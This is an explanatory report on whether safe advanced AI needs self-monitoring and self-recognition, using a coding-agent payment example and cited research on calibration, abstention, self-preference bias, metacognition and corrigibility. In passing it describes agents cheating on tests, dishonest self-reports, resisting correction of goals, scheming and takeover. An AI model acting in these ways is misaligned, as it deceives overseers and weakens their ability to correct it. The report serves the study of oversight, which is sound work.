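# Whether Safe Advanced AI Needs Self-Monitoring and Self-Recognition, and What Their Absence Means for Oversight

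## What self-recognition and self-monitoring are, and where oversight relies on them

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, for self-recognition and self-monitoring. Self-recognition is a system's ability to tell its own output from text or actions that another model or a person produced. Self-monitoring is its ability to track its own work as it proceeds, notice errors or risks, and respond to them. Both are often called self-awareness, which *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters* (Miller and Rajakumar, 2024) defines, without including consciousness, as a model's ability to reason about itself, its situation, its capabilities and its limits. Researchers disagree about whether an advanced AI system could be safe without these capacities. Companies already let models check their own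 work.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands, to make its payment system retry card charges that time out. The agent writes the change, reviews it, approves it and merges it into the company's code. A week later, some customers find two charges on their statements, and an engineer asks the agent what it changed and why. Most of this is ordinary practice. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Attribution Bias* that coding agents write code and then review their own pull requests (proposals to merge a change).

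### Four capacities

The story involves four capacities that are easy to confuse: recognising the change as one's own, noticing the fault in it (a charge can time out and still go through), reporting truthfully what one did, and knowing what kind of system one is.

Researchers can test recognition in isolation. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten models samples of text and asked each model whether it had written them. In a separate task, each model had to pick the writer from a list of all ten. But a model can answer "yes" for reasons other than recognizing its own writing. One of the ten, GLM, often mistook itself for Claude, associated Claude with good writing, and judged authorship largely by how good the text was. This is an example of the quality heuristic, which means claiming authorship of a text because it seems good, regardless of who wrote it.

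To notice the double charge, a reviewer has to understand payments but doesn't need to know who wrote the code. Much of the research on this ability to notice faults measures calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated agent gives 90% confidence to each of a hundred changes, about ninety of them should work.

A truthful report says what the agent changed and why. The agent can find out what it changed by reading the merged code, as any engineer could. Explaining why is harder, because a language model works from its context window, the text available to it while it produces output. A session opened a week later lacks the earlier reasoning unless someone saved it and supplies it. Without that record, the agent's explanation may be a plausible reconstruction. Even if it is correct, a reconstruction is not introspection in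 the strict sense, which requires a report about an internal state to be both accurate and caused by that state.

Situational awareness is a system's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. It is part of the system's self-model, which is whatever the system represents about its own identity, abilities, limits and dispositions. General knowledge about AI is not enough for situational awareness. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of a system that has learned that certain systems should send users regular updates, but sends none because it does not know that it is such a system. Miller and Rajakumar show a small test of the same gap, in which a model is asked about the moon landing and told to answer in Dutch if it is an AI and in English if it is not. GPT-3.5 answered in English, and o1-preview, a model from late 2024, answered in Dutch.

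Each capacity can exist without the others. Bai and colleagues measured one of these gaps: nine of the ten models named their own family correctly every time they were asked who they were, but the group did about as well as chance at identifying who had written a text. The other gaps follow from what each task requires. The agent could recognise its own naming and commenting habits in the payment code and still miss the double charge. It could also find the double charge while believing it was another company's model. With a full log, it could accurately explain a change to the engineer even if it would never have recognised that change as its own among others. It could also notice the fault while working and leave it out of its report.

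### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had a vocabulary for such cases well before language models existed. The general term is metacognition, the monitoring and regulating of one's own cognitive processes, and self-monitoring is part of it. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, trace this vocabulary to John Flavell's work of 1979 and to the scheme Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens published in 1990.

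Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide a thinking system into two levels. The object level does the task, such as memorising vocabulary for an exam, and the meta level holds a running model of how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, as when a student notices that they have not yet learned a word. Control is the flow in the other direction, and it starts, continues or stops an action, as when the student goes over the word again or closes the book. Control gives the meta level no information about the object level, so the system also needs monitoring.

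A system can monitor itself without changing its behavior in response. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless car with a subsystem that watches the operating parameters and reports errors but cannot change how the car drives. The payment agent would be in the same position if it noted a possible double charge in its review and merged the change anyway. Self-monitoring can also be wrong. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students studied each item until they were sure they could recall all of them, and then recalled 49%. The *Metacognition* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes one possible cause, an illusion of correctness that arises when people reason hurriedly and their answers come to them easily.

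Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, applied the scheme to 20 language models. After most of the questions, each model had to say whether it would keep or withdraw the answer it had just given. The measure is the difference between two rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{withdraw} \mid \text{right})$$

A model's score is the percentage of its wrong answers that it withdraws minus the percentage of its right answers that it withdraws. Withdrawing 45% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones scores 40 points, while keeping or withdrawing every answer scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 39.4 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked higher on accuracy, averaged minus 1. DeepSeek R1 withdrew at least 91% of its answers on each of these tasks, although nearly all of them were right. Even Sonnet showed this sensitivity only after answering. On a separate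 task, where models could ask for a hint before answering, it answered without one 98.6% of the time.

Cacioli reads the Gemini pattern as consistent with monitoring without control. It seems equally consistent with no monitoring, since a model that keeps every answer gives no sign of what, if anything, it has noticed. Each figure comes from a single run, but the results still make it hard to treat accuracy as a stand-in for self-monitoring. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) draws on the same psychology to argue that monitoring becomes useful only when something acts on it. Before a model attempts a problem, the paper's method asks whether it expects to solve it. A learned rule in the surrounding software then uses the model's self-assessments to steer the work.

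None of this implies consciousness. The scheme consists of two levels, a model of one level held at the other, and the direction in which information flows between them. An engineer can look for all of these without asking whether the system feels anything. Nelson and Narens relied on people's reports about their own minds, but treated them like the image from a telescope being tested, as output with distortions to be measured. Ji and colleagues apply the same approach to AI. They define metacognition as a functional capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, and make no claim about subjective awareness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that writers on language models apply the term metacognition to anything from confidence scores to a model's spoken reflections on its output. It proposes asking of each finding what the model monitors, how anyone knows,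 and whether the result affects what the model does next.

### Which self

"Its own work" is ambiguous when the worker is a language model. The self may be the running instance, which is one session with one context window. It may be the model, the trained network that thousands of sessions share. Or it may be the model family, a developer's series of successive models, such as GPT or Claude. In the payment case, if the company opens a fresh session for the review, the reviewer is the same model but a different instance. If the developer releases an update during the week, the engineer's question goes to a different model of the same family.

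Results on self-recognition depend on whether an experiment tests for the instance, the model or the model family. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate an action more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn of the conversation, but that stating that the same model produced it has little effect. In that experiment, the instance seems to matter more than the model. The test by Bai and colleagues used a list of exact models as candidates, and many models have not learned their own exact name because their training data predates their release. GPT-5 sometimes rejected "gpt-5" as a fake. However, every family except GPT had only one member on the list, so a model from any other family needed only its family name to find its own entry.

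### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who say that self-monitoring is necessary for safe AI may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that an advanced system without it cannot be safe, whatever safeguards people build around the system. A single safe advanced system that lacked self-monitoring would refute this claim. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion article by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, defines safe AI as AI that avoids the risks of harmful failure, whether from incompetence or malevolence, which makes the claim a broad one.

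A narrower claim is that a particular oversight arrangement cannot work without it. If the payment company relies only on the agent's review, the agent must be able to find faults in its own code. If the agent fails to, the company has learned that this arrangement is a bad one, but a different one might have worked.

The remaining claim is that the function must exist somewhere in the whole system, though perhaps outside the model. A test suite that simulates a timed-out charge would catch the fault, and a second model or an engineer might too. Ji and colleagues allow for this by spreading monitoring and control across verifiers, memory stores, tools and the workflow around a model. Someone can consistently accept this claim and reject the boldest one, and much of the apparent disagreement over self-monitoring may come from people having different claims in mind. Most experiments provide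 direct evidence only about particular arrangements. For example, a finding that models fail to recognise their own text counts against any procedure that depends on recognition, but leaves open whether safety requires such a procedure.

### What overseers assume

Common ways of overseeing models rely on three assumptions about what models know of their own work. One, used in quality control, is that a model can check its own work. Khullar and colleagues point out that developers often use such checks to decide whether an action goes ahead, so a lenient check lets a bad action through. The checker is often a model judge, a language model that grades, compares or approves outputs. A judge assessing its own model's work can be biased in two ways. Self-preference is a tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. Self-attribution bias is a tendency to rate the same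 action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the judge's own.

Assigning responsibility assumes that acts can be traced to an agent that owns them. Bai and colleagues state a strong version of this assumption, in which accountability requires ownership and ownership requires self-recognition, so a model cannot be held responsible for outputs it does not recognise. A provenance record, such as a log, signature, watermark or identifier, is external evidence of which system produced something. It would tie the payment change to the agent whatever the agent said about it, but it leaves open whether the agent owns the act.

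In self-audit, an overseer uses a model's report on its own past conduct or dispositions as evidence. The engineer wants this kind of report from the agent a week later. Self-audit assumes that a model can report on itself, but the report can fail because the model is ignorant or because it is dishonest, and an overseer may not be able to tell which.

Developers can change how well a model meets any of these assumptions through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Bai and colleagues suggest improving self-recognition by training models on pairs of texts, one of their own and one by another model. So a poor result today may reflect what developers have trained for more than what is possible. Fine-tuning can also affect behavior beyond the tasks in its examples. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples,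 such as insecure code, begins to behave badly across many unrelated tasks.

Some researchers, including Johnson and colleagues, hold that safe AI depends on better metacognition, because a system with a good self-model could anticipate its failures and one that monitored itself continually could recognise high-risk moments. Others expect larger models and better training to make systems reliable enough, and see no need to pursue self-monitoring as a separate goal. A third group would keep a system's self-awareness low and check the system from outside, because the deceptive behaviour they most fear requires sophisticated self-awareness, as Miller and Rajakumar observe.

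## The case that safe advanced AI must monitor itself

Researchers give different reasons for believing that a safe advanced AI system must monitor itself. Some argue from situations that nobody planned for, some from agents that direct their own learning, and some from control theory. Others want to keep a mostly well-behaved system from drifting. A further argument, that nobody can hold a system accountable for work it does not recognise as its own, concerns responsibility more than safety. These arguments lead to different conclusions, and some of the papers have stronger titles than their arguments justify.

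### When familiar methods fail

The most developed argument concerns robustness, a system's ability to keep working in conditions it has not encountered before. Johnson and colleagues begin with problems that no formula settles, because the values at stake may not fit on one scale, nobody may be able to list the possible outcomes, or the situation may lie far outside past experience. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, analogies and stories about how things are likely to go. These methods often conflict, and each works only under some conditions. So a reasoner must also manage them by seeking the information a method needs, choosing between methods that disagree, and checking whether the result is plausible. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. To do so, she has to notice that, despite her expertise,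 this case goes beyond what she knows.

Applied to AI, the argument looks like this:

1. An advanced system will meet situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. Any fixed method will fail in some of them.
3. A failing method is dangerous unless something detects the failure in time.
4. So a safe advanced system needs a process that checks its methods as it goes.

Johnson and colleagues extend the point to goals. A goal written in advance is likely to be wrong in some detail or to go out of date, and a sensible person fills in what an instruction leaves unsaid. Someone who tells an agent to retry card charges that time out, for example, assumes that nobody should pay twice. An agent that noticed a retry would probably charge a customer twice could stop and ask. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this kind of reasoning may have to supplement alignment, the effort to give AI systems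 the goals their users intend, or perhaps replace it. Their evidence comes mainly from human psychology, and they apply it to machines by analogy. They report no experiment in which better metacognition made an AI system safer.

A position paper from May 2026 adds some mathematics. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, want metacognition to become a general design principle. Their version covers effort as well as error: a system should watch its own state and spend more computation where a problem is hard or a mistake would be expensive. They express this as a single quantity to minimise:

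$$\min_{w,\,w'}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{c_i\sim\pi_{w'}}\Big[\text{loss}\big(x_i, f_w(x_i; c_i)\big)+\alpha\,\text{cost}(c_i)\Big]+\beta\,\lVert\pi_{w'}\rVert$$

Here $f_w$ is the part that does the task, $x_i$ is one case, and $c_i$ is the mode in which the system handles that case, such as a quick or a thorough check. The controller $\pi_{w'}$ picks the mode. The bracket adds the harm from mistakes to a penalty for the chosen mode, and the last term is a penalty for the controller. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ scale the two penalties.

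Suppose the payment agent has to review 100 changes, ten of which contain a serious fault. A quick review costs 1 unit and misses the fault, a thorough one costs 5 and finds it, and each missed fault costs 20. Reviewing everything quickly costs 300 units, and reviewing everything thoroughly costs 500. A controller that sends only the ten faulty changes for thorough review reduces the total to 140, plus its own running costs. If it picks out only five of the ten, the total is 220 plus those running costs. If it picks out none, the company pays 300 plus the running costs, which is more than it would pay for quick reviews without a controller.

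The benefit therefore depends on the signal the controller uses to identify risky cases, which Chuprov and colleagues call a cue. They concede that cues fail in both people and machines, because the model that produces the cue makes its own errors. They also cite a finding that accurate error detection can lower a classifier's overall performance, because detecting a wrong label does not identify the right one.

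Novel situations make this harder, because the cue has to work where the method breaks down, yet developers can tune it only on situations they already have. One design that Johnson and colleagues suggest would pause a system whenever its confidence falls below a threshold learned from validation data (examples held back from training). In an unfamiliar situation, that threshold may be as unsuitable as the method it guards. This is a serious gap in the argument, which relies most on self-monitoring in unfamiliar situations, where there is the least reason to trust it.

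The step from "something must detect the failure" to "the system itself must detect it" is weaker still. Johnson and colleagues do not insist on it, and their possible designs include separate auditor modules that criticise the main system's output and debates between independently trained systems. Chuprov and colleagues present an even clearer case of checking from outside. Their experiment uses federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a shared model on their own data and send the results to a central server to combine. Twenty clients learned to classify retinal scans, and four of them flipped every label in their training data. The experiment tested six rules for the server to spot and exclude suspicious updates. Two of them, Trimmed Mean and Bulyan, failed to exclude all the bad clients in some rounds, and the shared model ended with larger errors. Chuprov and colleagues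 treat the whole network as one metacognitive system, and in that sense it does monitor itself, but no client had to detect anything wrong with its own data.

They have a better reply to people who would generate several answers and verify them afterwards. Real-time and safety-critical work may not leave time for that. This is a good reason to put the check close to the action, though a separate monitor on the same vehicle or server could be just as close.

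Ji and colleagues make a bolder claim in the other position paper from May 2026. Their goal is self-governance, in which a generative system regulates its own activity. They write that nobody can specify, design or evaluate self-governance without aligning metacognition at three levels: the functions it serves, the procedures that carry them out, and the setting in which people use the results. Their example is software that tells rejected loan applicants what to change, such as raising their income by a certain amount. This advice can be correct about the lender's model but useless to the applicant, so the system has to decide whether to present, qualify or withhold it.

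However, Ji and colleagues build self-governance into their definition of metacognition, so self-governance without metacognition is nearly a contradiction. The claim is therefore little help in deciding whether a system could be safe if people and other programs governed it. The loan case is also a thought experiment, so it cannot show that a system with aligned levels behaves better than one without them.

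### Agents that direct their own learning

A system that learns as it works faces new situations partly because it keeps changing. *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) focuses on agents that acquire new abilities with little supervision, by practising tasks and then updating their weights, memory or tools. Someone or something has to judge what such an agent can already do, plan what it should learn and how, and evaluate whether the learning worked. Liu and van der Schaar call this management extrinsic when people fix it in advance and intrinsic when the agent does it.

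They assume that an improving agent will move into new kinds of task and outgrow the level of ability its designers had in mind. A fixed procedure suits only some tasks and levels of ability, so they conclude that sustained, general self-improvement requires the agent to manage at least part of the process itself. Suppose the payment agent learned only from whether its changes passed the company's tests. It would learn nothing about faults the tests do not cover, and once its changes passed nearly every test, it would have little left to learn from.

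But an outside procedure does not have to stay fixed, because the company's engineers could write new tests. Liu and van der Schaar object that this requires repeated human work and slows progress, but that objection concerns effort and speed rather than feasibility. One of their own examples also counts against having the agent evaluate itself. They cite 2024 research by Song and colleagues on self-improvement loops that lose their effect as a model's ability to produce solutions outgrows its ability to evaluate them. An agent that took over its own evaluation would have the same weakness.

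The supporting evidence consists of three older systems:

- STaR (2022) fine-tuned a model on its own successful reasoning, using a procedure that people had designed from start to finish.
- Voyager (2023), an agent that played the computer game Minecraft, kept track of its skills and chose its own next tasks.
- Generative Agents (2023) placed simulated characters in a small town, where they reflected on their experiences and changed their later plans.

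Liu and van der Schaar observe that the agents with more intrinsic management made more sustained progress, especially in the variety and novelty of what they learned. They call these observations preliminary and ask for systematic studies. Their caution is justified, because the three systems did such different things that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of self-management. The best evidence comes from a comparison within one system, Voyager, which did better when it set its own curriculum than when it followed one written by experts. Even there, people had fixed how it learned, and the experiment measured skills and items in a game, not safety.

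On safety, Liu and van der Schaar ask for more outside monitoring. They warn that a fully self-directed agent could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values. They want hard limits that people review as the agent improves, and tools for tracing its decisions about its own learning. Until strong monitoring exists, they would confine learning by trial and error to isolated test environments. They favour sharing the work between people and the agent. For example, people might set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them, or they might hand over more control as the agent proves trustworthy. Someone outside the agent would have to judge when it was trustworthy enough.

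If agents do outgrow fixed checks, an agent may need to evaluate itself to keep improving, and its overseers will need checks that change as it does. Only the agent's need to evaluate itself supports self-monitoring, and it concerns progress more than safety.

### Catching slips in a mostly well-behaved system

Seth Herd's argument in *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026) is more directly about safety. He uses "slop" for work that looks convincing but is wrong. He expects developers to ask AI systems for help with the unsolved problems of alignment. If those systems get better at complex reasoning but not at finding their own mistakes, people may accept flawed work that they cannot fully check. A tendency to agree with the user makes this more likely. Herd thinks this could be a more typical cause of disaster than a system that schemes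 against its developers.

People make the same kinds of mistake, but they have habits for catching them, such as double-checking a step, looking for the best case against a favourite conclusion, or asking how much a question matters before settling it. Herd suspects that language models have fewer such habits and use them less well. His main evidence is a November 2025 study that compared reasoning by 18 models with people thinking aloud about the same problems. It found that the people spent much more time thinking about their own thinking. Prompting models to do more of this helped on some problems but made performance worse almost as often.

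Herd then extends the argument from mistakes to misconduct. A system that usually behaves well may still, in a particular context, act against most of its training and instructions. If it paused to inspect its plan, it might find that it did not endorse the plan and reject it. Herd gives the example of a coding agent about to cheat on its tests, and compares the pause to a person feeling an urge to punch someone and thinking better of it. This check could become more valuable once systems have lasting memories, because without it a single bad idea could become a permanent goal. An agent with good metacognitive skills would notice that it was about to store a new high-priority goal and ask whether that goal fitted its others.

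This benefit depends on the rest of the system being well aligned. Herd acknowledges that the skills would stabilise whatever alignment a system already has, and would make a misaligned system more consistently and competently misaligned. He doesn't know how to define a system's overall alignment, or how good it would have to be. He also thinks that better metacognition could hide misalignment and lead developers to put less effort into fixing it. Before relying on a system's self-correction, an overseer would need independent evidence that its considered judgement was better than its first impulse.

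A reader's comment on the essay points to another weak premise. Current training often rewards slop in conversation, because people like agreeable answers. A model could therefore get better at spotting errors while its training still gave little incentive to remove the ones that please users. Herd agrees that this cause of slop would remain. He expects more pressure for correct answers where AI systems replace human work, but accepts that the gains may appear mainly in areas such as coding, where answers are easier to check. He also reports that signals of correctness inside early reasoning models did not transfer very well between topics. That would limit error-catching on the open-ended questions where he most wants it, and adds to the doubts about cues in unfamiliar situations.

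Herd writes "I'm not advocating for this" and presents his essay as a description of work already under way and what it might mean for alignment. He hesitated to publish it because metacognitive skills would also make AI systems more capable in general and bring forward systems that could take over from humans, which he considers highly dangerous. He leans towards thinking it would be good for metacognition to advance faster than other capabilities, but does not know whether the benefits would outpace the capability gains. He also expects the techniques for training these skills to work up to about the human level and probably to fail soon after, so on his account they are a temporary aid to use alongside other safeguards.

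### What the good regulator theorem proves

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The theorem does not support the following argument for self-monitoring, though it seems to put it on firmer ground: good control requires a model, a safe AI system must control itself, and so it must have a model of itself.

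Its setting has three parts. A system is in some state $s$, and each state has a fixed probability. A regulator responds with an action $r$, following a rule $P(r \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action in each state. The state and the action together determine an outcome $z$. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy:

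$$H(Z) = -\sum_z P(z)\log P(z)$$

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and rises as the outcomes become more evenly spread.

The proof first shows that in the most successful regulators, all the actions used in a given state lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that a regulator sometimes takes one action in a state and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Always taking the action whose outcome is already at least as common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so this regulator was not the most successful one possible. The proof then considers the simplest of the most successful regulators. When several actions lead to the same outcome in a state, the simplest regulator always takes the same one. Its action therefore depends only on the state of the system, so $r = h(s)$ for some function $h$, which is what it means here for the regulator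 to be a model.

When a card charge times out, it may or may not have gone through, and the payment agent can retry it or leave it alone. If the agent retries only the charges that did not go through, every customer pays exactly once. This rule is just a two-line table, but it is a model of the payment system in Conant and Ashby's sense.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions. It assumes that the regulator can match its action to the true state of the system, but a timeout hides that state. It defines success as predictability, so a regulator that always produced the same bad outcome could score perfectly. It also covers only regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, not those that are merely good enough.

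The proof establishes less than the word "model" suggests. Conant and Ashby's abstract calls the regulator isomorphic with the system, which would normally mean an exact match, but $h$ can assign the same action to many different states. If one action worked in every state, a regulator that always took that action would still qualify as a model. The glossary entry *Law of Regulatory Models* on Principia Cybernetica Web uses the looser term "homomorphic", which allows a representation to merge different states into one.

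The theorem does not require the regulator to represent itself. Conant and Ashby conclude that the brain must model its environment. Their result applies to self-monitoring only if the agent's own work is treated as the system that needs regulating, as Nelson and Narens do with their object level and meta level. Whatever regulates the work must then be a model of it. But this applies equally to a test suite, a second AI model or a human engineer, so the theorem gives no reason to put the regulator inside the agent. If anything, it suggests that outside overseers need a good model of the AI system they oversee.

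### A system that allows for its own flaws

A corrigible system accepts its developers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of corrigibility does include a requirement about how the system sees itself. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* starts from how programmers see a system they have built. They think that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything drastic without asking. The hard problem is to build a system that sees itself the same way and behaves as if it were thinking "my design may contain errors".

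The premises are that designers will miss some mistakes, and that a system that fully trusts its own calculations has reason to resist correction whenever those calculations count against correction. A correctable system must therefore allow that its calculations may be wrong. Suppose the payment agent calculates that rewriting the whole payment system overnight would save the company an enormous sum. An agent that fully trusts this estimate will go ahead, while one that reasons as Yudkowsky wants will treat such an extreme estimate as a possible sign of a flaw and ask the engineer first.

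The agent can ask for approval without having found an error in its calculation, because it believes in general that errors are possible. In this report's terms, Yudkowsky's account concerns the self-model, while the robustness argument concerns self-monitoring. A system could have either one without the other. An agent excellent at finding bugs might still be certain that its goals were right, and so resist anyone who tried to change them.

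The weakest premise is that doubt leads a system to defer. If the doubt is ordinary uncertainty, further evidence can reduce it, and a system that became confident enough would no longer have a reason to defer. Yudkowsky's version needs doubt that persists as the system grows more confident, but the description of that attitude does not include a way to produce it. A system may also be correctable without doubting itself. Max Harms, whose proposal Robert Wilbin summarises alongside a podcast interview, would train a system whose only objective is to defer to human control, with no moral values or other goals. Harms argues that other goals are what give a system reasons to resist shutdown. If his approach worked, the system would accept correction because that was its aim, whether or not it believed it was flawed.

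### Which sense of "necessary" each argument reaches

The robustness argument shows that monitoring must happen somewhere in the whole system. To prove that no advanced AI could be safe without self-monitoring, its supporters would also have to show that outside monitors must always be too slow or too inaccurate. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Chuprov and colleagues try to show this. Ji and colleagues write in terms of impossibility, but they allow the monitoring to happen outside the model, so they too conclude only that the system as a whole needs it.

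Liu and van der Schaar support only the claim that an agent left to improve itself with little human help probably has to judge its own learning. The word "require" in their title is stronger than their evidence, which they call preliminary. The requirement they describe is for continued improvement, and a developer could avoid it by not letting a system direct its own learning.

Herd argues only that self-monitoring is useful, and only in systems whose alignment is already good enough. His point about slop implies that self-monitoring is necessary in one case, when people rely on AI for research that neither they nor any other system can check. The good regulator theorem supports at most a version of the whole-system claim. Under its assumptions, whatever regulates an AI system best and most simply must be a model of that system.

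Of these arguments, only Yudkowsky's is meant to establish the claim in its strongest sense. If safety requires correctability, and correctability requires self-doubt, then no outside safeguard can make up for a lack of self-doubt. Neither condition has been established. People might reliably stop a system without self-doubt, and Harms's proposal would make a system correctable without relying on self-doubt. Even if both conditions held, they would show only that a safe system needs a particular kind of self-model, and a system with that self-model might still be unable to find any mistakes in its own work.

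## The case that scale and better training are enough

Developers might never have to build self-monitoring as a separate part of an AI system. People who trust larger models and better training may claim that self-monitoring appears by itself as models grow, that targeted training can supply it where it is missing, or that ordinary safety training makes a model safe whether or not it has any self-model. They often fail to distinguish these claims. The first two are compatible with the view that a safe system must notice its own errors, but the third denies it. The first two also conflict wherever developers have to train self-monitoring deliberately, because growth did not produce it there.

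### Self-monitoring as a by-product of growth

The case for growth starts with how language models learn. During training, a model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the penalty is larger when it gave the actual next word a low probability. This discourages false confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives every answer 80% confidence, and gets 62 right. It is badly calibrated, because its confidence is 18 points above its success rate. If the same kind of penalty applied to its confidence $p$, the average penalty would be

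$$-0.62\ln p-0.38\ln(1-p)$$

This penalty is 0.75 when $p$ is 0.80 and reaches its minimum, 0.66, when $p$ is 0.62. A model can therefore lower its penalty by matching its confidence to its success rate, and larger models are generally better at finding such improvements. On this argument, a model that learns to predict well also becomes calibrated, without separate training.

Early results fitted the argument. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that, with the right prompt, a model could estimate the probability that its answer was correct, and that larger models gave better-calibrated estimates (as described in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

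Calibration alone would not protect the payment company. A model that gave all 100 answers 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help identify the 38 wrong answers. An overseer also needs the model to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A common measure of this is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

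A model also has to act on its confidence. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this without asking models to describe themselves, because they were trained on so much introspective writing that they can imitate it convincingly. The method was adapted from experiments that let an uncertain animal skip a trial. Ackerman tested 17 models that six companies released between February 2024 and August 2025. Each model first took a baseline test. Some questions were science problems that need reasoning and others asked for obscure facts, and both kinds had multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

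In the Delegate Game, a model sees how an invented teammate did on 50 questions. It then answers each new question itself or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. But it could also delegate questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman adjusted for features such as subject, length and human difficulty ratings. After that adjustment, the correlation between a model's success on a question in the baseline test and its decision to answer it in the game never exceeded 0.3. Baseline success therefore explained at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in decisions that those features left unexplained.

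Baseline success is a rough proxy for confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. For models whose probabilities were available, the AUC of those probabilities was only between 0.5 and 0.75. Ackerman measured uncertainty by how widely a model's probabilities were spread over the answer options. The best correlation was close to 0.5, which explains about 25% of the remaining variation.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman tells the model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. A model's answer can also change because the prompt changed, so Ackerman compared the result with a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". A model that changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game would score 0.5, because it gained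 40 of the 80 percentage points available. The best models scored about 0.5.

Ackerman describes the ability as limited in three ways. It is coarse, as the small effects show. It depends on the setting, and few models showed it on all four question sets. It also seems to differ from human self-knowledge, because the models least certain of an answer at baseline were more likely to change it, whereas a person would find an old answer easiest to avoid if they had been sure of it. This comparison still rests on intuition, since Ackerman's 2026 poster for ICLR, a machine learning conference, lists human baselines as future work.

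Newer models generally did better in both games, which supports the growth claim, but other results count against it. Among the models whose probabilities Ackerman could examine, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the small GPT-4o Mini showed, on both sets of multiple-choice questions, an ability to anticipate their answers that rival explanations could not account for. All three come from the same developer, which suggests that training matters more than size. GPT-5's weak results in the Delegate Game may reflect a reluctance to hand over questions, a bias Ackerman found in nearly every test of an OpenAI model. In Cacioli's more recent battery of tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but far worse at withdrawing its wrong answers.

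Size made even less difference to abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer when there isn't a good one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. In one example, the model must say how much of a drug to give a dog that needs 5mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. They compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and found that size had almost no effect on average abstention.

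AbstentionBench is an imperfect test of self-monitoring, because noticing that the dog's weight is missing requires attention to the question and perhaps no self-knowledge. But the payment agent would need the same habit of stopping when something essential is missing, and making these models larger did not instill it.

Herd has a possible explanation for why scale might not be enough. Almost any text displays grammar, fewer texts lay out a chain of reasoning, and fewer still show how someone decided what to think about next or when to check a step. People do much of this without noticing, so they rarely write it down. A model that learns mainly from text would then have much less evidence about how people manage their thinking than about what that thinking produces. Together with the test results, this makes scale alone an unreliable way to produce self-monitoring, although a confidence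 signal does seem to strengthen as models grow.

### What targeted training can change

If models rarely monitor themselves well, the reason may be that developers have rarely rewarded them for it. A simple scoring rule shows how this could happen. Suppose that in training a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores better on average than an honest admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ points, answering pays only when the chance of being right, $p$, satisfies

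$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses four points, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. Developers can set the penalty according to how much harm a mistake would do.

Some of the best evidence that training matters comes from cases where it made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out long chains of reasoning before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they were worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. When a question lacked information needed to answer it, they often invented that information. With more room to reason, one of them, s1.1, became more accurate on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

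Two models from early 2025 are a narrow basis for a claim about reasoning training in general. Results from OpenAI's o1 were mixed when Kirichenko and colleagues varied its reasoning effort. But they found a similar effect in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers saved copies at successive stages of training. Training on example answers and then on human preferences improved abstention in most scenarios, but later training with rewards for verifiably correct answers worsened it. For questions whose context lacked a key detail, abstention dropped sharply during the training on example answers, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

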